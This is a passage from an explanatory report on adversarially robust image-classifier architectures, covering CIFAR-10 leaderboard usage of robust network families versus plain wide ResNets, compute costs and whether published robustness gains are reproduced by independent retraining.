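The transformers also take a lot of compute to train. At the speed Wu and colleagues report, and if each epoch has 50,000 images, the longest run would take nearly 43 hours on a TPU v4-256, a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

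### Which networks researchers use now

Few researchers have built on the robust families. Only five of the 99 entries on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard use them, and four of those come from the families' designers. The fifth is the MeanSparse version of the Ra network. Of the ten entries dated 2024, nine use plain WRNs, and two of those nine combine them with an ordinary ResNet. No entry is dated 2025 or 2026, so the Ra network's fourth place is also partly due to a lack of new submissions.

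Recent papers outside the leaderboard show a similar preference. SORA and GRAPE, both from 2026, use ResNet-18, and Yu, Su and Zhu ran their 2026 study of activation functions on ResNet-18 and WRN-28-10. This is sensible for a new training method, since researchers can run a small network many times and compare results on a familiar one with older work. Bartoldson and colleagues said they used WRNs because they are familiar. Wu and colleagues chose WRN-28-10 over WRN-70-16 for one experiment because their compute was limited.

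The SiLU activation has spread more widely than the families themselves. Bartoldson and colleagues used it in all their networks, and leading plain WRNs had it before the Ra study recommended it.

A leaderboard score confirms the robustness of one set of published weights, but not that another team would get the same gain by retraining the design. The clearest independent retraining is still the RobustResNet team's run of WRN-34-R, which found a smaller but definite gain under plain TRADES. Singh and colleagues tested RobArch's published weights without retraining them, and the MeanSparse group started from an already trained Ra network.

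Wu and colleagues retrained a plain WRN-28-10 with Wang and colleagues' 2,400-epoch recipe, but changed the optimiser and its settings. They got 67.42%, compared with the published 67.31%. An outside team can therefore match Wang and colleagues' results, which gives some support to using those published WRNs as the baseline for the Ra networks. The support is indirect because Peng and colleagues' unusually low baselines came from the shorter, 400-epoch recipe.
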